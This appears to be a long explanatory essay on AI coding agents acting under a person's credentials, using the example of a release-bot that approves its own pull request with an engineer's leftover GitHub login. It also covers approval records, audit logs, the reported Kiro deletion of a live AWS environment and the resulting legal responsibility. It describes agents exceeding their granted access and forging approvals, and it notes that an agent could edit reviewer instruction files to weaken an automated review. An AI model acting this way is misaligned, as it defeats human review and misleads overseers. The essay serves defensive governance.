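The agent hit a technical problem and used the login it had. No credential had failed, so this was impersonation without fallback. The description of this single incident comes from Balić himself, but he had little to gain by inventing it. It shows how an outsider comes to believe the wrong name, because the report was competent and covered a subject Balić was working on, so its content gave Shaked no reason to doubt that Balić wrote it. Shaked also had to take Balić's explanation on trust, because a developer who regretted an issue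 he had written himself could have sent the same message.

### What goes wrong in an incident

Suppose the version that release-bot published that night starts breaking customers' systems, and the engineer on call opens the log. The approval is under Alice's name, so he wakes her, but she knows nothing about it. He may suspect that someone has stolen her account and start examining her laptop and recent emails, while the script that caused the trouble is still running. He needs to reach whoever looks after release-bot, but the approval doesn't mention release-bot.

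He also has to decide which credential to revoke. Revoking release-bot's own token would achieve nothing because it has already expired, but Alice's login on release-bot's machine still works. An owner of the company's GitHub enterprise account can use the token hash to search for every event associated with one token, as GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes. The search may also turn up earlier nights when release-bot used the login unnoticed. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced a test version of hashes for the tokens and keys used in Git operations, so the log may also identify Alice's credential if the agent pushed code with it.

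Suspending Alice's account would be quicker than finding the right token, but it would lock out the engineer who last repaired the machine. It would also stop anything else that runs on her credentials, perhaps including scheduled jobs the team had forgotten. Revoking one token does less damage if she hasn't used it elsewhere.

It is safer to stop release-bot first, then revoke Alice's token, then look for other logins on the machine. If the engineer revokes the token while release-bot is still running, the script or the agent may switch to any other person's login it can reach. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. If the agent can fall back to people's credentials, those are among the ones to revoke.

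Revoking a credential does not correct the history. If release-bot also signed commits with one of Alice's keys, those GitHub has already verified keep their "Verified" mark after she revokes the key, because GitHub stores the result of the original check and does not repeat it. A colleague who reads the code next year will see the mark and no sign of the incident, unless someone adds a note.

Behavioural monitoring of Alice's account also becomes less useful. It compares new activity with the account's usual patterns, such as its hours, addresses and kinds of action. If Alice works only by day, an approval at three in the morning stands out. But after release-bot has used her login on several nights, a system that learns from past activity may treat night-time approvals as normal, making a thief who used her token at night harder to spot. If the system keeps raising alarms instead, the security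 team may get used to dismissing them as release-bot's.

Monitoring works best where normal activity varies little. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that can hide where internet traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour. Tor traffic is conspicuous on a test system, but an approval by Alice on her own team's repository is harder to spot because only the hour is unusual.

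### Would the agent's transcript settle it?

Software for running agents can save a transcript of each session, with the instructions, the model's replies and the commands it ran. If release-bot's transcript contains the review command, the wrong name on GitHub may hardly matter, because anyone can look up what happened. Such a transcript is a good answer to many of the problems above, but only if four conditions hold, and a team that has not planned for them will probably fail to meet at least one.

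The team must keep the transcript long enough to investigate a wrong approval, which may go unnoticed for months. A transcript stored only on a temporary machine is lost when the machine is deleted. Even for GitHub's own agents, the filtered audit log view described in GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* goes back only 180 days.

The record must also be complete enough to show the switch in credentials. release-bot's transcript might contain only the command that started the script and a message that it succeeded. The script called gh, which selected Alice's token without any input from the model. A reader of the transcript would naturally assume that release-bot had acted under its own name. To prevent this, the software has to record which account the server recognised for each action. Records of long sessions can also lose text. When GitHub streams records of Copilot use to its customers,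 it trims any request or response that would exceed one megabyte and flags the cut.

The transcript also needs protection from the agent. If release-bot can write to the folder that holds its transcripts, it can change or delete them, even by accident with a careless clean-up command. Sending a copy elsewhere as the session runs removes much of this risk. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) describes how Copilot, GitHub's family of AI coding tools, can do this by streaming prompts, responses and tool calls to a collector the customer chooses. A company that runs a different agent has to arrange something similar itself.

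Finally, the transcript and the server's log entry need a shared identifier. Without one, an investigator has to match them by time and action. That would probably work for a lone approval in the middle of the night, but it becomes guesswork when Alice and the agent are both busy in the same repository.

GitHub has built such links for its own agents. Their audit log entries can carry a session identifier and a field showing that the actor is an agent. Commits from its cloud-based coding agent name Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a line in the commit message that links to the session's logs. Because a commit message is free text, somebody could copy that line into an unrelated commit, so an investigator should also check that the session log contains the commit.

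release-bot gets none of this from GitHub, because gh sends an ordinary request with Alice's token and no session identifier. The company could get part of the way by having its software save an identifier for each request, if the server returns one that also appears in the log. GitHub's audit log has a field for a request identifier, but the team would need to test whether it matches anything that gh receives.

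A matching transcript is strong evidence that the agent acted, but a missing one is much weaker evidence that Alice did, because the agent may have run in a session that nobody recorded. The company can use the lack of a transcript against her only if it knows it recorded every session with access to her login. On the night of the release, it did not even know that release-bot had that access.

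## What happens to approvals when an agent acts as a person?

The company's repository requires an approval from someone other than the author. This is a form of separation of duties, the rule that nobody can be the only approver of their own change. Companies apply the same rule to money, for example by having one employee prepare a payment and another release it. A mistake then gets through only if both people miss it, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

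An approval on a pull request should be evidence that a second person saw this change and agreed to it. Even an honest approval can fail to show this, because a hurried colleague may approve without reading the code or may have read an earlier version. After the fallback on release-bot's machine, the approval provides no such evidence because no second person was involved.

GitHub compares the account that opened the pull request with the account that approved it, but it has no way to check who read the change. This works as long as every person and program uses only one account and doesn't share it. Once release-bot can also use Alice's login, the comparison can accept a change that nobody reviewed or reject a genuine review.

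### Which combinations defeat the rule?

The table shows what can happen when release-bot writes a change, depending on whose login it uses at each step. Bob is another engineer on Alice's team.

| Situation | What the record shows | What happened | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| release-bot writes as itself and Alice reviews | release-bot wrote, Alice approved | The same | The rule holds |
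| release-bot writes as Alice, and Alice tries to review | Alice wrote, nobody approved | release-bot wrote, and GitHub refused Alice's approval | The rule holds but blocks a genuine reviewer |
| release-bot writes as itself and its script approves as Alice | release-bot wrote, Alice approved | release-bot wrote, and nobody reviewed | Defeats the rule |
| release-bot writes as Alice and Bob reviews | Alice wrote, Bob approved | release-bot wrote, and Bob reviewed in the belief that Alice had written it | Weakens the rule |
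| release-bot writes as Alice and approves as itself | Alice wrote, release-bot approved | release-bot did both, and nobody else reviewed | Defeats the rule |

The false approval looks the same as a genuine review by Alice, so an auditor who checks only that a second account gave approval will find nothing wrong.

When release-bot submits a change as Alice, GitHub won't accept her approval. This does no direct harm, because the change waits for another reviewer. But Alice repaired release-bot's machine last month and may be the best person to check its work. If nobody else is available, the team will be tempted to let release-bot's own account approve the change, which would defeat the rule against approving one's own work.

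Bob's review is harder to judge. He read the change and didn't write it, so his approval satisfies the rule as written. But the record suggests that two people understood the change, when only Bob had looked at it. He may also have read it less carefully than he would have if it had come from release-bot, because he trusts Alice and assumes she tested it. If he asks her why a setting changed, she won't know.

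Someone can set up an agent to write under a person's name and approve under its own. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the forum of the coding program Cursor, a user describes an automation that approves low-risk pull requests and assigns reviewers to riskier ones. The automation could not approve pull requests from the user's other Cursor automations because they all used the same GitHub account, cursor[bot].

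A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, suggested two workarounds. The user could connect a personal GitHub account, so that GitHub would attribute the pull requests to the user. GitHub would then let cursor[bot] approve them, the reply noted, because the identities would be different. Or the user could set up a separate GitHub App to approve them.

Both workarounds pass GitHub's check that the author and approver are different accounts, but neither adds a person who reads the change. The separate App at least keeps the user's name off work that the user didn't do. The user's aim was reasonable, since a person's click on a minor documentation change may add very little. A team that agrees can openly drop the approval requirement for those files, so that nobody mistakes the record for evidence that a second person reviewed the change.

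### GitHub's rules for its own agent

Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, opens pull requests under its own name when someone gives it a task. This separate identity keeps the agent's work from appearing as a person's. But if Alice asks Copilot for a change and then approves it, the author and the approver are different accounts even though Alice is the only person who has looked at the change.

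GitHub closes this gap by treating the person who made the request much like an author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve before the change can merge. GitHub's descriptions of the mechanism differ. It lists preventing the requester from approving as one of its safeguards, but in May 2026 it explained that the requester can approve and the approval won't count. Either way, the change can't merge on the requester's approval alone, though under the second description a pull request could display an approval that has no effect.

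Some agents start on a schedule, so nobody requests the individual task. For Copilot's automations, GitHub attributes the work to the person who created the automation and bars that person from approving it. By the same logic, the engineer who set release-bot to run every night should not approve its pull requests. But release-bot has an ordinary account, and GitHub doesn't identify who set it up or who asks it for changes. The company would have to make and enforce that rule itself. Even Alice's genuine review in the table is independent only if she did not ask for the change.

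GitHub also prevents the agent from approving or merging any pull request, and from marking its own drafts as ready for review. These limits apply to Copilot's identity, so they would not restrict another program that had found Alice's token.

Copilot's cloud agent has also signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. A reviewer can therefore check that a commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it. Before the change, the agent could not work in repositories that require signed commits. If release-bot's commits had carried its own signature, Bob could have found out that Alice had not written them.

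Since June 2026, a GitHub search for Alice's pull requests has included those that Copilot opened at her direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). A new dashboard lists the author of such a pull request as the user "with Copilot". Automatically generated release notes also name both the user and Copilot. In the example in GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), a change that GitHub used to credit to @copilot is now credited to @monalisa with @copilot.

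These labels help a colleague find the person behind an agent's change, but the broader search results no longer contain only what Alice wrote herself. GitHub planned to extend the broader search to the interfaces that programs use on 16 July, so a company script that relies on author searches to check who wrote what may need an update.

The largest change concerns a different feature, Copilot code review, which examines pull requests and comments on them. Its reviews do not count toward required approvals by default, as GitHub explains, because Copilot leaves a comment instead of an approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to change that. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* sets out the conditions:

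- The setting is off by default, and administrators control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository.
- A repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve.
- If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, and Copilot has to review the new version.

A month earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests written by Copilot cloud agent, which had previously received only a limited review when the review was requested automatically. One Copilot product can therefore review another's code, but GitHub didn't specify in its announcement of the approval feature whether such a review can also count as the required approval. In June, GitHub still stated that a human must review and merge the agent's pull requests, but in its later instructions, *Review output from Copilot*, it asks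 only for "another reviewer". Before switching the setting on, a team that depends on a human check should use a trial repository to test whether Copilot's review of the agent's code counts as the required approval.

### What does a machine's approval certify?

If the company lets Copilot approve release-bot's version updates, the next pull request will show release-bot as the author and Copilot as the approver. Both names are correct, which is an improvement on a false approval in Alice's name. The record is good evidence that an identified system examined this version and judged it ready to merge.

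Copilot's approval is not evidence that a person saw the change or agreed to it. If the company's policy requires a second person, the approval satisfies the setting on GitHub but not the policy. If the company decides that a machine's check is enough for small updates, it should write this into the policy, because an auditor who sees "one approval" may otherwise assume that a colleague gave it. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the service, so even modest use of the new setting could change what an approval there usually means.

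Copilot's approval doesn't certify that the code is correct. GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and that careful human review should supplement it. People miss problems too, and they don't always check. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool, and its survey asked about developers' checks before a commit, which come earlier than a colleague's review. The survey still gives some support to the main argument for machine review, which is that software can run the same check on every change, even when people are busy.

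A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it notices what the author missed. Suppose 10 of release-bot's next 100 changes contain a fault. A reviewer that catches 70% of faults of every kind would leave 3 on average. Now suppose the reviewer runs on a model similar to the author's and misses 5 of the faults for the same reason the author made them. If it catches 70% of the other 5, it would leave 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 faults on average, more than twice as many.

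These figures are only an illustration, but they show why two accounts may provide less protection than they appear to. A team can't remove the overlap by choosing another model for Copilot's reviews, because GitHub selects the models and does not support switching. The team could use a different model to write the code, or keep a human reviewer for changes where an error that both models miss would cause serious harm.

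A pull request can also change the instructions that Copilot follows when reviewing it. A team can put files in the repository that tell Copilot what to look for, and GitHub notes that Copilot reads them from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that the team can test new instructions before merging them. If release-bot edited such a file to tell reviewers to ignore configuration settings, Copilot might follow the new text while reviewing release-bot's configuration changes. A human reviewer would be more likely to ask why the instructions had changed.

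The company could leave the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve. It could also require a particular team to approve those files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the examples of a data team that must review every database file and a security team that must give two reviews for authentication files. This rule compensates for the limits of machine review, but it does little against fallback, because if Alice belongs to the required team, an approval from her leftover login will count as the team's.

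### The Kiro outage

A dispute about a missing second approval also followed an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

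The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The newspaper also reported that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. Amazon described the event as extremely limited, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and said that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had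 been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless its user configures it otherwise.

The newspaper's sources also said that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment in December.

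Both accounts of the permissions can be true, because an agent that inherits its operator's permissions will have too many if the operator's role is too broad. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But a second approval might have prevented the deletion whether a person or the agent started it. Amazon doesn't claim in its rebuttal that the engineer needed one, and it lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards.

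The Decoder finds those late safeguards hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of user error. That criticism seems too harsh, because peer review protects against people's mistakes as well as a tool's. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made the more useful point to TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not".

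Neither side mentions a failed credential, so this was not credential fallback. As with release-bot, though, an agent acted with a person's authority and no second person checked the action. Kiro's own request for authorisation would not have supplied that check, because the engineer using Kiro would have been approving a change made on their own behalf.

The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the new requirement covers access by agents. If an agent has its own identity, the engineer who gave it the task could act as its peer, unless Amazon excludes requesters as GitHub does.

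Amazon later tightened its rules, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which again relies on the Financial Times. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. A rule like this works only when people know that an agent was involved. If Bob's company had such a rule, he would have had no reason to apply it to a change that appeared to be Alice's own work.

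### Approving a single action

A pull request leaves time for review because the change has no effect until it is merged. Agents also need approval for single actions that take effect immediately, such as publishing a new version or deleting a storage volume. GitHub has this kind of approval for Copilot cloud agent. When the agent pushes code, automated jobs such as tests do not run until a person clicks a button, because those jobs may have access to tokens and other secrets. The wait delays the agent's work, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators skip this approval.

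If something goes wrong, an investigator needs to know what the click covered. Suppose Alice agrees one afternoon that release-bot may publish version 2.4 that evening. A useful approval record would bind her consent to the following details:

| What the record binds | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Alice | Nobody can check whether the approver had the authority to consent |
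| Exact operation and target | Publish version 2.4, built from one identified commit, on the company's download site | release-bot could publish different code, or publish it elsewhere |
| Agent | release-bot | Another program could use the approval |
| Credential to be used | release-bot's publishing token | release-bot could act with wider permissions or under another name |
| Time of approval | 5 pm on Tuesday | An investigator could not tell whether consent came before the action |
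| Expiry | 11 pm on Tuesday | release-bot could use the approval next week |

The record should identify the credential by its account and a reference number. It should not contain the token, because anyone who read the record could use the token.

GitHub's shorter review record doesn't include an agent, credential or expiry. While it may be enough for a colleague's opinion of some code, it is too little for approving an action that a program will carry out hours later.

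Recording the limits of an approval doesn't enforce them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and has no way to detect that the user approved only one message to one person.

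One of the designs in their survey, SUDP, avoids this by binding the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation and giving the credentials to a custodian, a separate component that carries out the operation. Applied to release-bot, the process could work like this:

1. release-bot submits a description of what it wants to publish, where, and with which credential.
2. Alice reads the description and approves it, and the system stores the record.
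3. In the evening, release-bot asks the custodian to publish.
4. The custodian checks that the request matches the record and that the approval has neither expired nor been withdrawn.
5. The custodian publishes the version with release-bot's token, which release-bot itself never receives.

The custodian also has to recognise a repeated request. If the connection breaks after the fourth step, release-bot may have no confirmation that the version went out and may try again. Zhou and Zhang recommend an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the receiving service can avoid performing one approved operation twice. Avoiding repetition matters more for a payment than for publishing the same file again. They also point out that withdrawing permission does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, so the record should keep the request and list its outcome as uncertain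 until someone has checked with the service.

### Why a change of credential should end the approval

Suppose release-bot's publishing token expires at 6 pm, and its software could publish with Alice's login instead. Alice's approval should lapse, and she should be asked again, even though the version, the download site and the agent are the ones she approved and the deadline has not passed.

Alice judged the risk of publishing with a token that could do nothing else. Her own login can do everything she can, so a mistake in the script could damage things the token could not reach. The log would also name her as the publisher, although she had agreed only that release-bot could publish the version. An auditor would then see her approving her own action. If the replacement login were Bob's, Alice could not have consented on his behalf.

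The reason for the failure matters too. If the download site had refused the token because someone had revoked release-bot's permission to publish, Alice's approval would predate that decision, and she might not know about it.

A strict rule could be a nuisance, because many tokens last only an hour. If every new token required a new approval, Alice would soon be clicking without reading. The record should therefore bind the account and its permissions, and leave the particular token free to change. As before, P(c) is the principal behind credential c. Let R(c) be the set of actions that the credential permits. If c′ replaces c before the approval expires, the approval should survive only if

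P(c′) = P(c) and R(c′) ⊆ R(c).

The second condition is that the new credential permits nothing the old one didn't. A refreshed token for release-bot with the same permissions meets both conditions, so Alice doesn't have to do anything. Her own login fails the first condition, and a broader token for release-bot's account fails only the second. Zhou and Zhang similarly propose reusing an approval while its conditions remain valid, and asking people again mainly when an agent needs more access or its authority is unclear.

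All of this depends on the approval coming from Alice. If a request with her token is enough to record her consent, a script that has access to her login can approve the publication as easily as it approved the pull request. She needs to confirm the publication in a way that release-bot cannot imitate, for example by touching a security key plugged into her laptop.

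## Is the person still responsible for what the log says they did?

Suppose Alice, an engineer, scheduled release-bot to run every night. Her manager might argue that she is responsible for the false approval recorded under her name, because she chose to run the program and left her login where it could use it. A program can't pay damages or lose its job, so a person has to answer for it, and she is the obvious one. If engineers could blame their agents, they would also have less reason to set them up carefully. AWS reportedly took a similar view of Kiro, treating the tool as an extension of the engineer operating it.

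The manager may well be right that Alice should answer for release-bot. But that doesn't make the log accurate, because people use the name in a log entry to answer three different questions:

- Who performed the action?
- Who authorised it?
- Who must answer for it, by explaining it, repairing the damage or accepting a penalty?

When Alice reads a colleague's change and approves it by hand, she is the one who acted, the one who approved, and the one responsible. When an agent is involved, these can be different parties.

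| What happened under Alice's name | Who performed it | Who authorised it | Who should probably answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice read a change and approved it | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| release-bot published a version with her token, as she had asked | release-bot | Alice | Alice |
| The script approved with her leftover login, and Alice had scheduled release-bot | The script | Nobody | Alice, perhaps with the script's author |
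| The script approved with her leftover login, and Bob had scheduled release-bot | The script | Nobody | Bob, perhaps with the script's author, and Alice for leaving her login there |

If Alice scheduled release-bot, she should answer for the approval logged under her name, even though she didn't perform it. If Bob scheduled the bot and Alice only repaired the machine, she bears at most a small part of the responsibility.

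Nobody authorised the approval in either case. The script's author never meant its review step for release-bot's own pull requests, and Alice had no authority to drop the requirement for a second person, so she couldn't have given release-bot that authority. The manager could reply that Alice, by scheduling release-bot, agreed to whatever it needs to do to publish a version. That is reasonable for routine steps such as uploading a file, but not for the approval.

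The distinction affects what the company should do next. If Alice had approved a bad change herself, her manager could ask her to review more carefully. That wouldn't help here, because the script will do the same thing the next time the token expires. Even if Alice accepts all the blame, nobody has reviewed the version. She or Bob can still read it the next morning and give a new approval under that date.

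### What does a valid login prove in law?

Alice's contract with GitHub gives her manager's view some support. Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, which took effect in April 2026, users are responsible for all activity under their accounts and must promptly report any unauthorised use. The person who sets up a machine account is responsible for what it does, and GitHub considers an organisation's owner responsible for actions on or through the organisation. GitHub could therefore hold Alice, the engineer who set up release-bot's account and the owner of the company's organisation responsible for the same pull request. Companies with an enterprise contract may have other terms. These clauses cover responsibility to GitHub, but they don't establish that Alice approved anything or how she and her employer should share the blame.

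The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), the main US law on electronic dealings, starts from the question of who acted. It is a model law, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, that gives electronic records and signatures the same standing as paper ones. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

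The act covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between two or more persons, so it may not apply to an approval inside one company. It would apply more clearly to a purchase. Suppose release-bot runs out of storage, finds that its login at the supplier has expired, and uses Alice's login to order more. The supplier's records would list Alice as the buyer.

The Massachusetts version of the act's attribution rule, the Legislature's *Section 9*, makes an electronic record or signature attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone can prove this "in any manner", including by showing how effective a security procedure was at identifying them. A login is such a procedure, so the supplier could offer it as evidence that Alice placed the order. Alice could reply that she was asleep, and that any program on the machine could have used her login.

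How much the login proves would depend on how hard it was for anyone else to use. If the supplier required a touch on a security key in Alice's laptop for every order, the login would be strong evidence that she was there. A token stored on release-bot's machine is much weaker evidence. It is even weaker evidence that she meant to buy anything, which matters because the act defines an electronic signature as something a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record".

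The supplier's better argument is that the company placed the order. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate actions or respond to records without review by an individual. According to the official comments, such an agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. A machine's actions bind its user even if no human reviewed the transaction, according to the introduction. A company counts as a person under the act, and the company uses release-bot.

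Arizona's version of section 9, *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature*, attributes a record to a person if it was the act of the person "or the person's electronic agent". On a plain reading, release-bot is the company's electronic agent, and it doesn't become Alice's by using her password. This is an interpretation, and a court might disagree if Alice had let release-bot order things in her name before, because the supplier would then have had some reason to rely on it.

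Section 14 of the act makes it hard for the company to escape the order on the grounds that nobody looked at it. Ohio's version, reproduced in the legal database Trellis, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably enter into binding transactions on a person's behalf.

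The commissioners assumed in 1999 that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, as release-bot's script does. An agent that hits an error and searches for other tokens fits that assumption less well. This matters because the comments justify the employer's responsibility partly on the ground that a tool has no will of its own. The commissioners foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act autonomously, and they left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

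### The user as the one who acts

A US federal appeals court has since treated an AI agent as a tool too, under a different law. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that shops on Amazon's website for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The appeals court threw out that order in August 2026 (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It found that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, through their own machines. The court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

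The court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in that statute and on those facts, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, such as a claim for damages. The decision is therefore too narrow for Alice's manager to cite as proof that an agent's actions belong to the person whose account it uses. Perplexity's users had also asked the assistant to shop. If release-bot orders storage with a login nobody gave it, a court would first have to decide who its user is, and the company that runs it seems a better candidate than Alice.

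The dispute continues. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge narrowed Amazon's amended lawsuit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

Websites can also enforce their contracts with users. The appeals court noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, and told shoppers that an unauthorised agent's access violated conditions they had agreed to. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Meta had said that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon's three complaints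 were all about Meta's conduct, but the terms it enforced bind the shopper. A website may therefore hold a person responsible for how a company designed its agent.

### Rules that expect one person behind each identity

Some rules go further than general contract law and require that an identity or signature belong to one person. An agent that uses Alice's login can cause her employer to break these rules even if the action was harmless.

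The strictest example is Part 11 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which governs electronic signatures on records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, such as drug manufacturing records. Each signature must be "unique to one individual". For signatures that don't rely on biometrics such as fingerprints, companies must also ensure that use by anyone other than the owner "requires collaboration of two or more individuals".

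Suppose Alice worked for a drug manufacturer and an agent signed a test record through a session she had left open. The manufacturer's controls would appear to have failed, because the rule requires that nobody else be able to use her signature unless at least two people collaborate, and no two people did. The rule refers to individuals, so whether a program counts as someone other than the owner is open to interpretation. But the rule is meant to ensure that only Alice can sign as Alice, and in this case the agent signed instead of her.

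Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their signatures. Alice's manager wants something close to this, but the rule pairs those policies with controls meant to stop anyone else from signing. If the employer lets an agent sign as Alice, holding her to the signature is harder to justify.

An ordinary GitHub approval would matter under Part 11 only if the company used it to sign a record the FDA requires. Even then, an approval made with a single stored token might not qualify as a signature, because Part 11 calls for a non-biometric signature to use at least two components, such as a user name and a password.

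The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to give users of systems that hold electronic patient information a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity". If an agent at a hospital loses its own access and opens patient files with a nurse's login, the hospital can no longer track who opened which file, which is the purpose of the unique name. On a narrow reading, the hospital would still meet the requirement, because it has given the nurse a unique name.

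The hospital would have more trouble with the Security Rule's separate requirement to verify that a person or entity seeking access is who they claim to be, because the system accepted the agent as the nurse. The Security Rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access and doesn't mention software agents, so it is less certain whether the agent needs its own unique name.

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change to certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit it. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally make that certification. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

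An agent could break this rule without using any credential. The sign-off is a line of text, and Git can add it automatically from the name in its settings. If those settings contain Alice's name, release-bot could certify a kernel change in her name. The project's documentation can't settle the legal question of whether Alice could be bound by a certification she never made.

The kernel's rule separates the questions of responsibility better than the others do. An agent may write the code, but a human has to authorise its submission and answer for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the project's maintainers agreed in 2025 that human accountability was non-negotiable and that contributors should disclose their tools. The first released version of the document called for an "Assisted-by" line on AI-assisted changes. With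 that line above Alice's sign-off, a reader could see that a tool had helped and that she was answering for the result.

GitHub's terms forbid several people from sharing one login, but release-bot is not a person, so its use of Alice's login may not count as sharing.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires records and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements would almost certainly not cover release-bot, which changes version numbers and configuration files.

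Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In most cases, organisations that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's design must allow those people to intervene or stop it.

The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but this general duty doesn't specify that each entry must name both the agent and the person whose credential it used. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for certain systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. A company could therefore keep every log the act lists and still have entries that name the wrong actor. Such logs are arguably of little use for monitoring.

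These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Whom do companies hold accountable?

Most companies will have to decide who is responsible for an agent's actions long before a court or regulator does, and they disagree. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) presents a survey of 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff, half of them in IT or security and half developers or engineers. 1Password, which sells password and credential management software, conducted the survey online between 26 May and 3 June 2026.

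The largest group of survey respondents, 24%, said team or department leadership is ultimately held accountable in practice for the actions of AI agents at their company. Another 19% named the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership, 13% the security team, and 5% the agent itself. When asked who *should* be accountable, 65% gave a different answer than before.

About one respondent in five said the user answers for the agent, so the manager's view of Alice is common but far from standard. The survey can't show what happens after a real incident, because it recorded employees' impressions, and some may never have seen a case. 1Password also benefits if companies worry about the problem. In the same survey, 53% of respondents said they would need clear accountability for each agent's actions before expanding their use of agents, and 51% wanted a complete audit trail.

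In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller of 1Password argues that responsibility should sit with whoever authorised the agent's access, "regardless of who was typing the prompts". This is a sensible rule for access that somebody granted, because that person could have refused or set limits. It is unclear how the rule applies to fallback, because somebody gave release-bot its own token but nobody decided that it could use Alice's login. Responsibility might fall on Alice for leaving the login, or on whoever runs the machine for failing to remove it, although neither of them authorised the bot to use it.

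### Can the law tie an agent to someone in advance?

Assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong can avoid such arguments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that participants in a workshop favoured this approach. They suggested strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it was not at fault, with a named party for each stage from configuring the model to deploying the agent. Each party could then take precautions and estimate its costs.

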